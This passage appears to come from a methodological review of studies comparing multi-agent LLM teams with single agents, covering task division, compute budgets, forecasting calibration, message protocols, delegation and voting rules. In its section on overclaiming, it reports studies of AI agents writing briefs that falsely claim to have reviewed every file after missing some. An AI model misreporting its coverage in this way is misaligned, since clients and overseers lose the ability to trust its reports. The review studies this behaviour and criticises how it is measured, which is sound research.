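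Logs from the two extremes suggest that a team helps when the task can be usefully divided among its agents. On a finance question, one agent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in turn covered less. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, which left only the third with necessary work, since looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory.

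Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a task divides into parts that agents can work on in parallel. The results on both benchmarks fit this conclusion, but finance questions and Minecraft recipes differ in many other ways, and they did not vary how easily a single task divides.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between benchmarks, with different teams and tasks. The study rebuilt six published multi-agent designs in one software environment and compared them with a single agent, using GPT-4.1 throughout. It ran 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks three times each. EvoAgent, which repeatedly modifies its agents' prompts, solved 79.7% of the tasks, compared with 76.7% for the single agent. The other five designs solved between 67.9% and 74.9%.

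The results behind these totals vary widely by benchmark. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss an answer, scored 85.3% on a test of following instructions, compared with 63.1% for the single agent. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, it scored 4.4%, compared with 48.9% for the single agent. Nearly two thirds of EvoAgent's advantage comes from BBH, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, and without it the lead shrinks from 3.1 to 1.2 percentage points. EvoAgent led by about three points in each of the three runs, but the runs used the same tasks, so their agreement is little evidence of how it would do on others.

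Whether a team outperforms a single agent also depends on the model. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching and reading files, a team design called Jarvis scored 46.7% with GPT-4.1, compared with 37.6% for the single agent. With the smaller model Qwen3-32B, all six teams did worse than the single agent, which scored 30.9%, and Jarvis scored 26.1%. Fu and colleagues ran each of these GAIA comparisons only once. Kim and colleagues found a similar dependence among newer models with the same general capability score. On BrowseComp-Plus, the best team raised GPT-5.2's score from 45% to 48% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 36% to 50%.

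### When a single agent already does well

When a single agent already solves most tasks, a team has little room to improve but still has to coordinate. Kim and colleagues estimate that additional agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. They get this number from a regression, fitted to all 260 configurations, that predicts a configuration's score from the model's capability, the number of tools and agents, the single-agent score and several measures of coordination.

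The threshold comes from two terms in the equation, 0.040*a* − 0.236*ap*, where *a* is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and *p* is the single-agent score in standard deviations from its average. Adding agents therefore changes the predicted score in proportion to 0.040 − 0.236*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 0.17 and negative when it is above. A *p* of 0.17 corresponds to a single-agent score of about 45%.

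The exact threshold deserves little weight because it depends on a coefficient, 0.040, whose 95% interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Some average scores also don't fit the threshold. On WorkBench, the decentralized team did better than a single agent that solved 62.9% of the tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the centralized team did much worse than a single agent that solved only 34.4%.

The statistics are also a problem because the 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark resemble one another. When the researchers adjusted for this, the *p*-value of the term −0.236*ap* rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They nevertheless call the loss of benefit their most robust finding and cite an adjusted *p*-value of 0.004. That value belongs to the coefficient for the single-agent score by itself, which is positive. It shows that configurations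 score higher where single agents score higher, not that adding agents becomes less useful. A term that combines the single-agent score with error amplification does support the conclusion (*p* = 0.030).

A separate check on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench looks stronger, because the 45% rule was right in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%). For example, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and up to 35% in a team, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and at most 55% in a team. But each score is based on only 20 tasks, so chance would produce some agreement with the rule even if the structure made no difference. Teams will rarely beat a single agent that scored high by luck, and at least one of the four teams will probably beat a single agent that scored low by luck.

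### What the error amplification figures measure

According to Kim and colleagues, independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by a factor of 4.4. Error amplification is a different measure from the task failure rate, because the single agent already fails 53% of tasks and an independent team can't fail 17 times as many.

The task-level measure divides the team's failure rate by the single agent's. Independent teams solved 37.0% of tasks on average and single agents 46.6%, so the ratio is (1 − 0.370)/(1 − 0.466) = 1.18. For centralized teams, which solved 46.3%, it is 1.01.

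The figures 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level measure, which uses the tokens in the logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. Decentralized teams score 7.8 on it and hybrid teams 5.1. The paper describes the estimate in words but gives no formula, so it is hard to check. The estimate also fits poorly with the paper's classification of errors, in which independent teams have no coordination failures because their agents don't coordinate. In the regression, trace-level amplification by itself had no detectable effect on scores (*p* = 0.658).

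The classification makes the orchestrator's contribution clearer. Agents left out information established earlier at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized ones, where the orchestrator checked their work before combining it. The software for independent teams only joined the agents' outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. The independent teams' poor results therefore don't apply to independent agents that decide by majority vote.

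Evaluators can also directly measure how often a team replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. Fu and colleagues did this for 371 school mathematics problems from one ChatEval run by comparing the first agent's answer with the team's final answer. The team changed 36 answers from correct to wrong and six from wrong to correct. In at least one case, the agents' messages still contained the correct answer, but the final output did not.

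### Predicting a score and choosing a structure

Kim and colleagues report that their equation has a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373 and picks the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations. The *R*² is modest, although the 87% sounds impressive. *R*² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. Cross-validated means that the researchers tested the equation on configurations they had left out when fitting it.

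Both can be true because choosing a structure only requires ranking the options correctly. Suppose the equation predicts that a model will solve 50% of the tasks alone, 60% in a centralized team and 45% in an independent one. The actual scores are 30%, 42% and 25%. Every prediction is at least 18 percentage points too high, which lowers *R*², but the centralized team is still the right choice. If the equation overestimates or underestimates a benchmark's difficulty, its predictions for all the structures are off by a similar amount, so the error largely cancels out when comparing them.

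Random choice would be right 20% of the time, and an equation that used only model capability was right 54% of the time. The held-out configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the rest, so the equation was fitted to results from other models on those tasks. It predicted scores poorly when the researchers left out a whole benchmark. For each of three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, it also predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with a score of 56%. The hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralized or decentralized team did best every time.

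The coordination measures add little to the prediction of scores. An equation with only model capability, tools and number of agents had an *R*² of 0.360, and the full 20-parameter equation raised this by 0.013.

### Dividing a fixed amount of thinking

A team may do better than a single agent only because it thinks more. Tran and Kiela tested this by giving both the same budget of thinking tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. They used FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. They ran the experiment with Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro), and a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. A separate model judged whether the answers were correct.

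The single agent spent the whole budget in one call. The five team designs divided it:

- sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, and one agent after another works on them;
- subtask-parallel: agents work on separate parts at the same time;
- parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question;
- debate: two agents answer and then criticise each other;
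- ensemble: several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

The sequential team is the closest match to a single agent, since both work through the question in order. The main difference is that the team has to write down its intermediate results and pass them on.

With 500 thinking tokens, averaged over the models and both question sets, the single agent answered 39.0% correctly, the debate team 38.0% and the sequential team 37.6%. Tran and Kiela conclude that at every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. It also used fewer thinking tokens than any team. The accuracy results agree with the data processing argument, but "indistinguishable" means only that the confidence intervals overlap, which can happen even when there is a real difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, answered 60.0% of the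 FRAMES questions correctly alone and 66.0% in both the sequential and the debate team.

At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, four of the five team designs outscored the single agent. The single agent averaged 29.0%, the sequential team 36.4% and the debate team 37.0%. Only the ensemble scored lower than the single agent, at 28.0%. Tran and Kiela attribute the teams' lead at this budget to its being too small for either arrangement to produce useful reasoning. This explains low scores in general, but not why most of the teams did better. These teams may have done some of their reasoning outside the budget, in the messages between agents. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES fit this explanation. The sequential team scored 65.4% with 100 thinking tokens and 66.0% with 500, so the limit apparently hardly affected it, whereas the single agent rose from 36.8% to 60.0%.

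The budget control was also flawed, because equal settings gave the team more reasoning than the single agent. Developers set Gemini's thinking budget through Google's programming interface, but the model doesn't necessarily use the full amount. The single agent's visible thinking levelled off well below the requested budget. A team with the same requested budget made several calls and produced more visible thinking in total. An evaluator who looked only at the settings could mistake the effect of this extra reasoning for an advantage of teamwork.

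To compensate, the researchers told the single agent to identify ambiguities, propose interpretations and choose one before answering, without changing its budget. With 500 tokens, this prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 39.1% to 42.3% on MuSiQue but lowered it from 60.0% to 45.0% on FRAMES. Changing the single agent's prompt can thus shift its score by more than the gap between a single agent and a team.

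### Calibration and discrimination in forecasts

Two teams with similar scores can make different kinds of errors. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov looked for such differences in forecasts for 100 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a probability. All the events were resolved after the training cutoff of their model, Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could look up each market's current and past prices but could not search the web.

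They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not. Lower is better. The Murphy decomposition splits this score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Reliability measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better.

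A forecaster gives a probability of 80% to each of five events, three of which happen, and 40% to each of five others, one of which happens.

- Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- Reliability compares 80% with the actual 60%, and 40% with the actual 20%. Both gaps are 0.2, so reliability is 0.2² = 0.04.
- Resolution compares the frequencies in the two groups, 60% and 20%, with the overall 40%. Both gaps are again 0.2, so resolution is also 0.04.

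The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.04 − 0.04 = 0.24. Someone who said 40% for every event would get the same score, with reliability and resolution both zero. But the first forecaster has useful information and is only overconfident. Lowering each of their forecasts by 20 percentage points would improve the score to 0.20, while the second forecaster has no calibration error to correct.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared five designs. In the independent ensemble, three agents made separate forecasts and the software averaged them. In the debate, three agents criticised and revised one another's forecasts. An orchestrator divided the question among three specialists and combined their answers. The pipeline passed the question from a researcher to an analyst and then to a forecaster. In the consensus design, three agents revised their forecasts until they nearly agreed or had completed three rounds.

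| Design | Brier score | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
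| Consensus | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

They wrote down a prediction for each design before the experiment. By their count, three of the five held, one of them only partly. The ensemble had moderate reliability and high resolution, as predicted. The debate had low resolution, but its reliability was only average. They also count the consensus design as a success because it had the lowest resolution, although its reliability value was the worst and they had predicted "very low REL relative to the convergence point". They expected the orchestrator to be well calibrated, and it was not. For the pipeline, they predicted only that everything would depend on its first stage, which almost any result would fit.

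Agreement between agents can make a forecast worse. On one question, the market gave the actress Renate Reinsve an 87% chance of an award nomination, which she went on to receive, and four designs forecast between 83% and 87%. The agents in the consensus design started from different forecasts and settled on 35%.

The differences between the designs may still be due to chance. Five designs give ten pairs to compare, and testing that many makes a false positive more likely, so the researchers required a *p*-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The smallest *p*-value was 0.075, so no pair would have passed even without the correction. The researchers estimate that about 500 questions would be enough to separate the consensus design from the others, and that most of the remaining comparisons would need between 1,100 and 2,500. The reliability and resolution values are also uncertain,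 because they come from ten groups of forecasts with about ten questions in each.

The differences in cost are much clearer. The orchestrator cost three times as much as the ensemble without forecasting better. None of the designs beat the market price, which had a Brier score of 0.152. The agents could see this price, so a program that repeated it would have done slightly better than the best team at almost no cost.

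### Choosing a fair single-agent baseline

All four studies control the comparison in some way, but they hold different things equal, so they answer different questions.

| Study | What the researchers held equal | What could differ | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Task prompts, tools and, by their account, reasoning tokens | Number of turns and apparently total tokens | Which structure works best with the same prompts and tools |
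| Tran and Kiela | Requested thinking tokens | Prompts, messages and the thinking actually used | Whether it helps to divide a fixed amount of thinking among agents |
| Nechepurenko and Shuvalov | Information, tools, prompt template and maximum output per call | Number of calls and total tokens | How team designs differ when all have the same information and each uses as much compute as it needs |
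| Fu and colleagues | Tools, scoring and step limits for each execution of an agent | Number of executions and total tokens | What accuracy and cost to expect when a complete team replaces the single agent |

The first row is uncertain because the figures in the paper conflict. Kim and colleagues say they matched the maximum number of steps and the reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. But their settings allowed a single agent ten steps, a decentralized team 27 and the working agents of a centralized team 45. Hybrid teams solved about as many tasks as single agents but only a fifth as many per token, which implies they used about five times the tokens. These statements could be consistent if messages between agents don't count as reasoning, but the paper doesn't explain this.

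Some of the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent may come from the additional steps if the teams had more compute. If the compute really was equal, each agent in a team had less than an agent working alone, which may explain part of the loss on PlanCraft.

Comparisons with unequal compute can still be informative, depending on which system used more and which solved more tasks. ChatEval used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent and solved fewer tasks overall, so a lack of compute can't explain its result. EvoAgent used 1.27 times as many and solved more, so the extra tokens may account for some or all of its gain. CAMEL, Jarvis and AutoGen used between a third and a half of the single agent's tokens and solved fewer tasks. We can't tell from the experiment by Fu and colleagues whether these three would have outperformed the single agent with the same number of tokens.

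A firm that wants to know whether to replace its single agent with the heat pump team can compare both as they are and report accuracy, cost and time. To find out whether dividing the work itself helps, it needs the single-agent baseline described earlier, with the same information and total tokens as the team. The single agent should also be able to use those tokens well, for example by revising its draft, summarising a long history or answering several times and taking a vote. Because a single agent that stops after one short answer leaves much of its token budget unused, the firm should record the tokens each system used as well as the limits it set.

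Prompt tuning and the choice of which team to report can also affect the comparison. Kim and colleagues used the same task prompts throughout, without tuning them for particular models, and note that tuning might change the results. A firm that spends a week improving its team's prompts should spend similar effort on the single agent's. If it tries five teams and reports only the best, chance alone will favour the team. It can avoid this by choosing the team on one set of tasks and comparing it with the single agent on another.

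Nechepurenko and Shuvalov compared the teams with one another and with the market price but included no single-agent baseline, so their experiment can't show whether any of the five designs forecasts better than Claude Opus 4.6 would alone.

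## Experiments that change roles, message rules, shared information or the decision rule

Comparing a single agent with a whole team changes several conditions at once, so the result doesn't show which one made the difference. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 change fewer conditions at a time. One changes the main agent's role, one the standard for carrying messages, two the information that agents have or pass on, and one the decision rule. Most of these changes also alter a second condition, which limits what the results show.

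### An instruction to delegate

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent that would normally do a whole review itself becomes a coordinator. The agent had to review a large set of files and write a one-page brief. The five scenarios ranged from a security audit of 100 code files to planning a software team's work from 519 documents. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set, such as a backup job that reports success while failing.

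In one condition, the prompt told the agent to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents, which are agents it starts and that report back to it. In the other, the prompt told it to do everything itself. The files and the rest of the prompt were identical. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models each ran 20 times per scenario in each condition, for a total of 1,200 runs. The agents followed the instruction every time.

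With subagents, the agents saw at least one line from an average of 97.3% of files, up from 86.9%, and saw 87.3% of the lines, up from 67.0%. They also reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. All three figures rose for every model.

The effect on honesty is harder to interpret. The researchers compared each brief's description of its coverage with the log of what the agents had opened. The counts in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

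| Result of the review | Working alone (600 runs) | With subagents (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 258 | 405 |
| Missed files and said so | 66 | 12 |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 69 | 85 |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 207 | 98 |

Smyth and colleagues count the last two results as misleading briefs. With subagents, misleading briefs fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% to 31% of all runs. Their share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, however, because the number of incomplete reviews fell even more sharply, from 342 to 195. A client is therefore less likely to be misled if the agent delegated, but if the agents did miss files, the brief is less likely to disclose that.

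The rise in the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading doesn't show that delegating made the agents less honest, because the instruction also changed which reviews were incomplete. Suppose an agent working alone misses files in ten runs and admits it in two. If subagents read the missing files in those two runs, all eight remaining incomplete reviews are misleading, even though the agent reports no differently than before.

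The counts also don't show what information the main agent had. The researchers counted a file as seen if any agent had seen part of it, but the main agent may have had only its subagents' reports. It may have repeated a subagent's false claim with no sign that it was false, or it may have ignored evidence of a gap.

The experiment shows why it matters who decides whether to delegate. In a separate set of runs where the agents could choose, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 55.8% of their incomplete reviews with subagents and 74.1% of those without, which looks like a benefit of delegating. When the prompt specified whether to delegate, the same two models' rates were 65.8% with subagents and 62.6% without, so the apparent benefit disappeared. Agents that could choose had delegated more in some scenarios than in others, so that comparison mixed the effect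 of delegating with the effect of the scenario.

The instruction changed the main agent's role and also added agents and links between them. Each run continued until the agent stopped by itself, so the groups could also use more compute. The researchers made the scenarios demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably lead to false claims, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary tasks.

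### Standards for carrying messages

Besides an interaction protocol, a multi-agent system needs a technical standard, also called a protocol, for packaging messages, delivering them and retrying if the receiver doesn't respond. In *ProtocolBench*, Du, Su and colleagues (2026) compared four such standards: A2A from Google, ACP from IBM, ANP and Agora. Within each scenario, they kept the model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B), prompts, agents and topology the same and changed only the standard, including its handling of retries and broken connections.

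The researchers measured completion with a planner-led team that answered questions about documents from GAIA. To measure delay, they had a coordinator distribute 1,000 queries among four workers. To measure recovery, they had eight agents in a ring answer questions while the software shut down three of them every two minutes and later let them rejoin. They also measured overhead as the time needed to encode and decode one message.

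| Measure | A2A | ACP | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, average | 9.29 | 5.25 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Quality of the work, rated 1 to 5 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.14 | 2.33 |
| Mean response time | 9.70 s | 9.66 s | 11.36 s | 13.14 s |
| Longest response time | 15.13 s | 14.24 s | 50.10 s | 28.21 s |
| Rate of finding answers after failures, relative to before | 99% | 92% | 87% | 81% |
| Recovery time | 8.00 s | 8.05 s | 8.00 s | 8.00 s |
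| Overhead per message with 4 workers | 1.20 ms | 0.13 ms | 1.60 ms | 4.00 ms |
| Overhead per message with 32 workers | 10.50 ms | 0.18 ms | 14.10 ms | 33.60 ms |

No standard was best on every measure. ACP had the shortest delays, finishing the whole queue in 40 minutes compared with Agora's 55, but its team completed the fewest document tasks. A2A's mean response time was not significantly different from ACP's, while ANP and Agora were clearly slower. However, ANP and Agora had all five of the security protections tested, while ACP and A2A lacked two of them, so a hospital might accept the longer delays.

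After the failures, all four systems recovered in about the same time but differed in how many answers they still found. Du and colleagues treat the number of answers found as a sign of whether messages still get through, not as a measure of accuracy. Even before the failures, the agents found answers to only about 15% of the questions.

Encoding and decoding take milliseconds, so they can't explain why the slowest standard was 3.5 seconds slower than the fastest. Du and colleagues attribute the delay to setting up secure sessions and choosing procedures, but that doesn't explain all the response times. The fastest reply took 0.24 seconds with ANP and 0.52 seconds with Agora, but almost seven seconds with A2A and ACP. Extra security work can't make a reply faster, so something else must also have differed, perhaps the way requests queued for the model.

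The same standard also performed differently in different software. The researchers built a program that picks a standard for each part of a system. In the failure test it picked A2A, and the system recovered in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 seconds with A2A earlier. For the queue it picked ACP, and the standard deviation of response times was 2.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds with ACP earlier. Since the standards were the same, these differences come from the surrounding software or from chance. An evaluator who reports only that the agents used A2A leaves out the surrounding software, which can affect the result.

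### What agents know about their peers

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how an agent's choice of which peer to delegate to depends on the information it is given about them. Eleven models took turns as the main agent on 425 tasks under five conditions (23,375 attempts in total). The main agent could send part of a task to any of the other models. Depending on the condition, it was given only their names or also descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses.

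To score each delegation, the researchers used a rule-based program that inferred from the log which skill the agent needed at that point. They counted a delegation as correct if it went to the peer with the highest success rate for that skill on earlier tasks. They call the share of correct delegations "routing precision". A random choice among ten peers would be correct about 10% of the time.

| What the main agent knew about its peers | Delegations scored | Routing precision |
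|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% |
| Descriptions from public sources, in the prompt | 227 | 7.5% |
| Statistics from earlier tasks, in the prompt | 250 | 20.8% |
| Summaries by two outside models, in the prompt | 233 | 15.5% |
| The same statistics, but only on request | 122 | 29.5% |

Providing statistics on request doubled the precision compared with providing names only, but hardly changed the success rate, which went from 40.7% to 40.8% on GAIA, from 69.5% to 69.4% on τ-bench (customer service dialogues) and from 53.6% to 53.9% on BFCL (calls to software functions). In a regression on all 23,375 attempts, no condition had a detectable effect on success.

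This is less surprising given how rarely the agents delegated. With names only, they delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA and almost never on τ-bench. With statistics on request, the GAIA rate fell to 0.19. Among the scored delegations, 48 of 339 (14.2%) were correct with names only, and 36 of 122 (29.5%) were correct with statistics on request. Precision rose because incorrect delegations fell from 291 to 86, although the agents also made fewer correct ones. An evaluator who reports precision should also report how often the agents delegated.

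The doubling is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Gao and colleagues ran each combination of model, benchmark and condition once. The scored delegations are about a third of the number that their delegation rates imply. Some models delegate much more than others, so the 122 delegations and the 339 may come mostly from different models. Results for a single model avoid this last problem. Gemini 3 Flash's precision on GAIA rose from 11% to 33%, and its success rate from 40.6% to 57.1%. But this was the largest improvement in the experiment, so chance probably contributed to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on the same tasks fell by 4.5 percentage points.

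Gao and colleagues' precision figures don't support their conclusion that the way agents receive a description matters more than its content. Only one pair of conditions changes how agents receive the description while keeping the statistics the same, and precision differs by 8.7 percentage points between them (20.8% against 29.5%). Among the three descriptions placed in the prompt, precision differs by up to 13.3 points (7.5% against 20.8%).

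### What gets lost when an agent hands over a question

A peer can also answer only the question it receives. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied simple requests for several unrelated facts, such as the publication years of five books. In the single-agent condition, one agent searched the web for all the facts. Under forced delegation, the main agent had no web access and had to send each item to a subagent, which searched and returned only its answer. Under optional delegation, the main agent could also answer from its own knowledge. The main agent and subagents always ran on the same model.

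The researchers tested four models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen3 model) on four kinds of facts: publication years, ages of Nobel laureates, economic growth rates and product launches. Some questions were about older facts, which the models could have learned in training, and others were about newer facts, which became available only after training. The table shows accuracy averaged over models and kinds of facts.

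| Arrangement | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Forced delegation | 77% | 66% |
| Optional delegation | 74% | 64% |

The delegating groups did worse on newer facts even though they were allowed more searches. For five books, the single agent could make ten searches, while the main agent could call subagents ten times, with two searches allowed per call.

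In the logs, one way the groups went wrong was that the main agent changed the question when it delegated the work. GPT-5 was asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but it told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of the same name. The subagent correctly answered 2015, which was the wrong answer to the original question. The data processing argument describes a different failure, in which information is lost on the way to the agent that answers.

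GPT-5 often added a guess about what kind of work a title was. When it was forced to delegate, these guesses were correct 93% of the time for older books and 6% for newer ones. When it worked alone, its guesses were also less accurate for newer books (63% correct), but it could check them against the search results. When it delegates, the subagent receives only the question, and the main agent never receives the search results.

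The main agent also can't see failed searches. When a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. The affected items may differ in difficulty, so the researchers also tried telling the subagents to report pages they couldn't open. This raised GPT-5's accuracy on questions about recent growth rates under forced delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below the single agent's 89%. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73% to 64%. Sending the main agent the subagent's complete log would preserve the missing information but also fill the main agent's context, which delegation was supposed to prevent.

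The averages hide large differences between models. Forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, kind of fact and period, and better in ten. Qwen3 did better with forced delegation in six of its eight combinations, by up to 25 percentage points. Some of these results are based on few facts. The newer Nobel questions cover only 24 laureates, and the 120 scored answers about newer products cover only 20 products.

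### Voting, consensus or a judge

Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, compared decision rules in discussions between copies of Llama 3 with different personas. There were three families of rules:

- consensus: each agent agrees or disagrees with the previous answer, and the discussion ends once enough agents in a row agree;
- voting: the agents discuss for three rounds, each writes an answer, and they vote on the answers;
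- judge: the agents discuss and write their answers in the same way, and an additional agent then writes the final answer.

The thesis tested these rules on seven datasets, with 152 to 375 questions from each and three runs. The table gives each family's average score for the model with 8 billion parameters, then for the one with 70 billion. The single agent in the table reasoned step by step before answering. The voting averages exclude approval voting, in which an agent can vote for several answers.

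| Dataset | Single agent | Consensus | Voting | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.1 / 75.5 | 54.0 / 72.7 | 51.7 / 73.8 | 53.7 / 72.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (advanced knowledge) | 32.2 / 60.8 | 36.0 / 57.2 | 31.1 / 54.6 | 33.5 / 58.0 |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 29.9 / 45.9 | 31.0 / 45.2 | 29.7 / 44.6 | 27.6 / 42.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a text) | 53.8 / 68.0 | 43.6 / 56.4 | 56.7 / 69.9 | 57.2 / 65.7 |
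| StrategyQA (reasoning in several steps) | 55.5 / 78.2 | 58.4 / 79.5 | 58.6 / 80.5 | 53.7 / 82.9 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 / 66.8 | 28.4 / 60.9 | 54.8 / 59.6 | 59.3 / 64.2 |
| Difficult mathematics | 8.7 / 26.7 | 9.7 / 23.2 | 8.4 / 12.0 | 9.2 / 19.2 |

Kaesberg concludes in the abstract that consensus works best on the first three datasets, which test knowledge, and that voting and judges work best on the other four, which test logic. A list of takeaways later in the thesis swaps voting and consensus. The smaller model's results partly support the abstract, because consensus had the best average on all three knowledge datasets.

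The larger model's results fit the conclusion much less well. On the murder mysteries, the small model scored 26 points higher with voting than with consensus, but Kaesberg warns that the small model had trouble following the prompt under consensus. With the larger model, which had no such trouble, the gap disappeared. In mathematics, the larger model scored almost twice as high with consensus as with voting, contrary to the conclusion. Voting has a large advantage with both models only on SQuAD 2.0, where the task is mostly to find a passage.

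Even there, the result depends on the mix of questions. Some SQuAD questions have no answer in the text, and the agents should say so. Consensus did better than voting on these questions but worse on the rest. A test set with enough unanswerable questions would therefore favour consensus, even with the same agents and rules.

The comparison changes the length of the discussion as well as the decision rule. On MMLU, 80% of the small model's discussions under majority consensus ended in the first round, while voting always required three rounds. In a test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall when agents had to talk for more rounds before voting. Some of the advantage of consensus may therefore come from stopping early. For many rules, an evaluator can avoid this problem by recording the agents' answers once and applying each rule to them.

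Results under approval voting can depend heavily on what happens when a vote produces no winner. The agents tended to approve most of the answers, so votes often ended in a tie. Discussions were limited to five rounds, and if there was still no winner, the software used the first agent's answer. On MMLU, 59% of the small model's discussions reached this limit. On StrategyQA, the larger model scored 46.4% with approval voting and 81.2% when each agent had one vote. Readers who know only the name of the rule would probably blame approval voting in general, rather than the combination of agents that approve most answers, a round limit and a fallback answer.

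With the larger model, the single agent scored higher than all three family averages on five of the seven datasets. Llama 3 was released in 2024, and current models may respond differently to these rules.

### Changing two conditions together

To measure how much the effect of one condition depends on another, an evaluator has to test all four combinations of two settings each. If *Q*(*a*, *b*) is the success rate with settings *a* and *b*, the joint effect is the difference between two differences:

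*J* = [*Q*(1, 1) − *Q*(0, 1)] − [*Q*(1, 0) − *Q*(0, 0)].

In the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues, *a* = 1 means forced delegation and *b* = 1 means newer facts. Delegation lowered accuracy by nine percentage points for newer facts and by about one point for older ones, a drop hidden by rounding in the table. *J* is therefore about −8 points. An evaluator who tested only older facts would have concluded that delegation did almost no harm. This is the clearest joint effect in the five studies, but only delegation is part of the system's design. The age of the facts concerns whether the model could already know the answer.

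Kaesberg used StrategyQA to test decision rules in combination with other design choices. Usually the first agent drafted an answer and the others responded to it. When every agent wrote its own first draft, the average score rose under every rule except majority consensus, where the small difference was within the variation between runs. Telling agents to be more critical also improved scores under the voting rules. Both results fit the example of the three reviewers, in which the rule matters only if the agents give different answers. But the results come from one dataset and three runs, and Kaesberg did not test whether the effects really differed between rules.

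An evaluator can't measure the joint effect of two changes if one of the four combinations is impossible. In another of these experiments, all agents answered at the same time and saw one another's answers only in the next round. Kaesberg could test this format with voting and with a judge but not with consensus, because the consensus rules require agents to respond in turn.

Gao and colleagues came close to testing every combination of peer description and delivery method, but the only description they tested on request was the statistics. Because they didn't test the other two this way, their results can't show whether looking up a description helps equally for all three.

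Smyth and colleagues found that the effect of delegating to subagents differed among three GPT models (*p* = 0.026). With subagents, incomplete reviews fell from 61 to 22 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, but only from 75 to 64 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Du and colleagues varied both the message standard and the number of workers. Going from four to 32 workers increased the overhead per message by about 40% with ACP and more than eightfold with Agora. This effect depends on both the message standard and the number of workers, but it amounts to about 30 milliseconds in a system that takes around ten seconds to respond.

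Experimental evidence on joint effects is therefore thin, especially for pairs of conditions that a designer controls. Kim and colleagues compared teams across many more combinations of structure, model and task, but each structure they tested combines several conditions.

One obstacle to measuring a joint effect is the number of runs required. Suppose an evaluator runs each of the four combinations 100 times, independently, and about half the runs succeed. The average effect of one condition then has a standard error of five percentage points, but the joint effect has a standard error of ten, because it is calculated from all four success rates without averaging any of them. The evaluator would need about 625 runs of each combination, or 2,500 in total, to measure a joint effect of eight points with a standard error of four.

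## Ranking models on fixed tasks and describing systems under stated conditions

Measuring joint effects takes many runs, so most people who compare models keep the conditions fixed. They run every model on the same tasks, with the same harness and scoring, and rank the models by average score. Whether the ranking helps someone working under other conditions depends on the joint effect between the model and the conditions.

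### The case for ranking on fixed tasks

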